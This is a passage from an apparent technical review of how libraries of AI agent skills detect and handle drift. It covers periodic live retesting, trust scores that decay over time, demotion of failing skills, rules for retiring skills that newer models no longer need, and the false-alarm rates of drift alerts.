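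Retesting can expose drift even when nobody knows what changed. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Mac Gregor Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, which creates skills for using websites' internal interfaces. Every six hours, Unbrowse sends read-only requests and compares the structure of each reply with the recorded structure. This can reveal a missing field, but not a field whose meaning has changed while its name and type stayed the same.

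If a library retests a skill every 30 days and drift is equally likely on any day, a skill broken by drift will stay labeled as verified for 15 days on average, provided the test can detect the problem. Many tests can't detect it. A test that uses a simulated database reply, as some of SkillFoundry's do, will keep passing however much the real database changes, and a test that always installs old package versions will miss problems that affect users who install new ones. Useful retesting therefore needs current software and live services, though these can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill.

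Expected answers can go out of date too. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that look up the expected value in a live system each time they run. This saves people from rewriting the tests, but any error in the live system becomes the expected answer.

An expiry date is cheaper because it needs no test. Bhardwaj proposes a gradual version in which a skill's trust score falls with the time since its last update:

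T(t) = T₀ e^(−0.01t),

where T₀ is the score at that update and t is the number of days since. The score halves about every 69 days. However, age is a poor guide to drift. K-Dense's method-validation skill, which uses only Python's standard library, would lose trust as fast as a skill that queries 78 online databases. An update may also leave the outdated part of a skill untouched. Unbrowse instead counts from the last successful check, which is more informative if the check is a good one.

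Automatic demotion works best for failures that produce an error. Unbrowse ranks unreliable skills lower and removes those with confirmed failures from search results until they pass again. It also counts consecutive failures, but did not yet use that count to demote skills when Tham and colleagues wrote. With checks every six hours, a rule that required three failures in a row would take 12 to 18 hours to demote a broken skill, but it would prevent demotions caused by short outages.

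A library might also remove skills that no longer help because newer models already know what they teach. One published rule removes a skill when an agent's scores with and without it differ by less than 0.10. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Gain* that the scores will also be similar if the agent fails both times. In their main test, the rule removed 57.5% of the skills where this happened, some of which needed repair or might have helped another model. They prefer to retire a skill only when the agent scores at least 0.8 without it. They found that the result differed between models, so a library would need a separate decision for each model. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes a system that can schedule new comparisons after a model update.

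Alerts point to skills that a known change might affect, but their usefulness depends on how common drift is. Suppose 5% of a 286-skill library has drifted. At the rates in its live scan, SkillGuard would flag about 8 of the 14 drifted skills and 20 of the 272 sound ones. Most alerts would be false, even though 86% were correct in the scan, where nearly half the skills had drifted. The false-alarm rate comes from only two cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Probing every address and version would be less useful, with about 4 correct alerts and 109 false ones at the rates in the first table.

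The best combination depends on the skill. One that queries online databases needs frequent live checks, while one built on a few scientific packages needs retesting when those packages change. K-Dense's method-validation skill has little software to monitor, but it relies on guidelines that regulators and standards bodies can revise, so someone who follows the field has to review it. Its header gives the date of its last review, 27 July 2026. A status label would be more useful if it also listed the versions of the software, data and guidelines used in the check, so that users could see whether any had changed.
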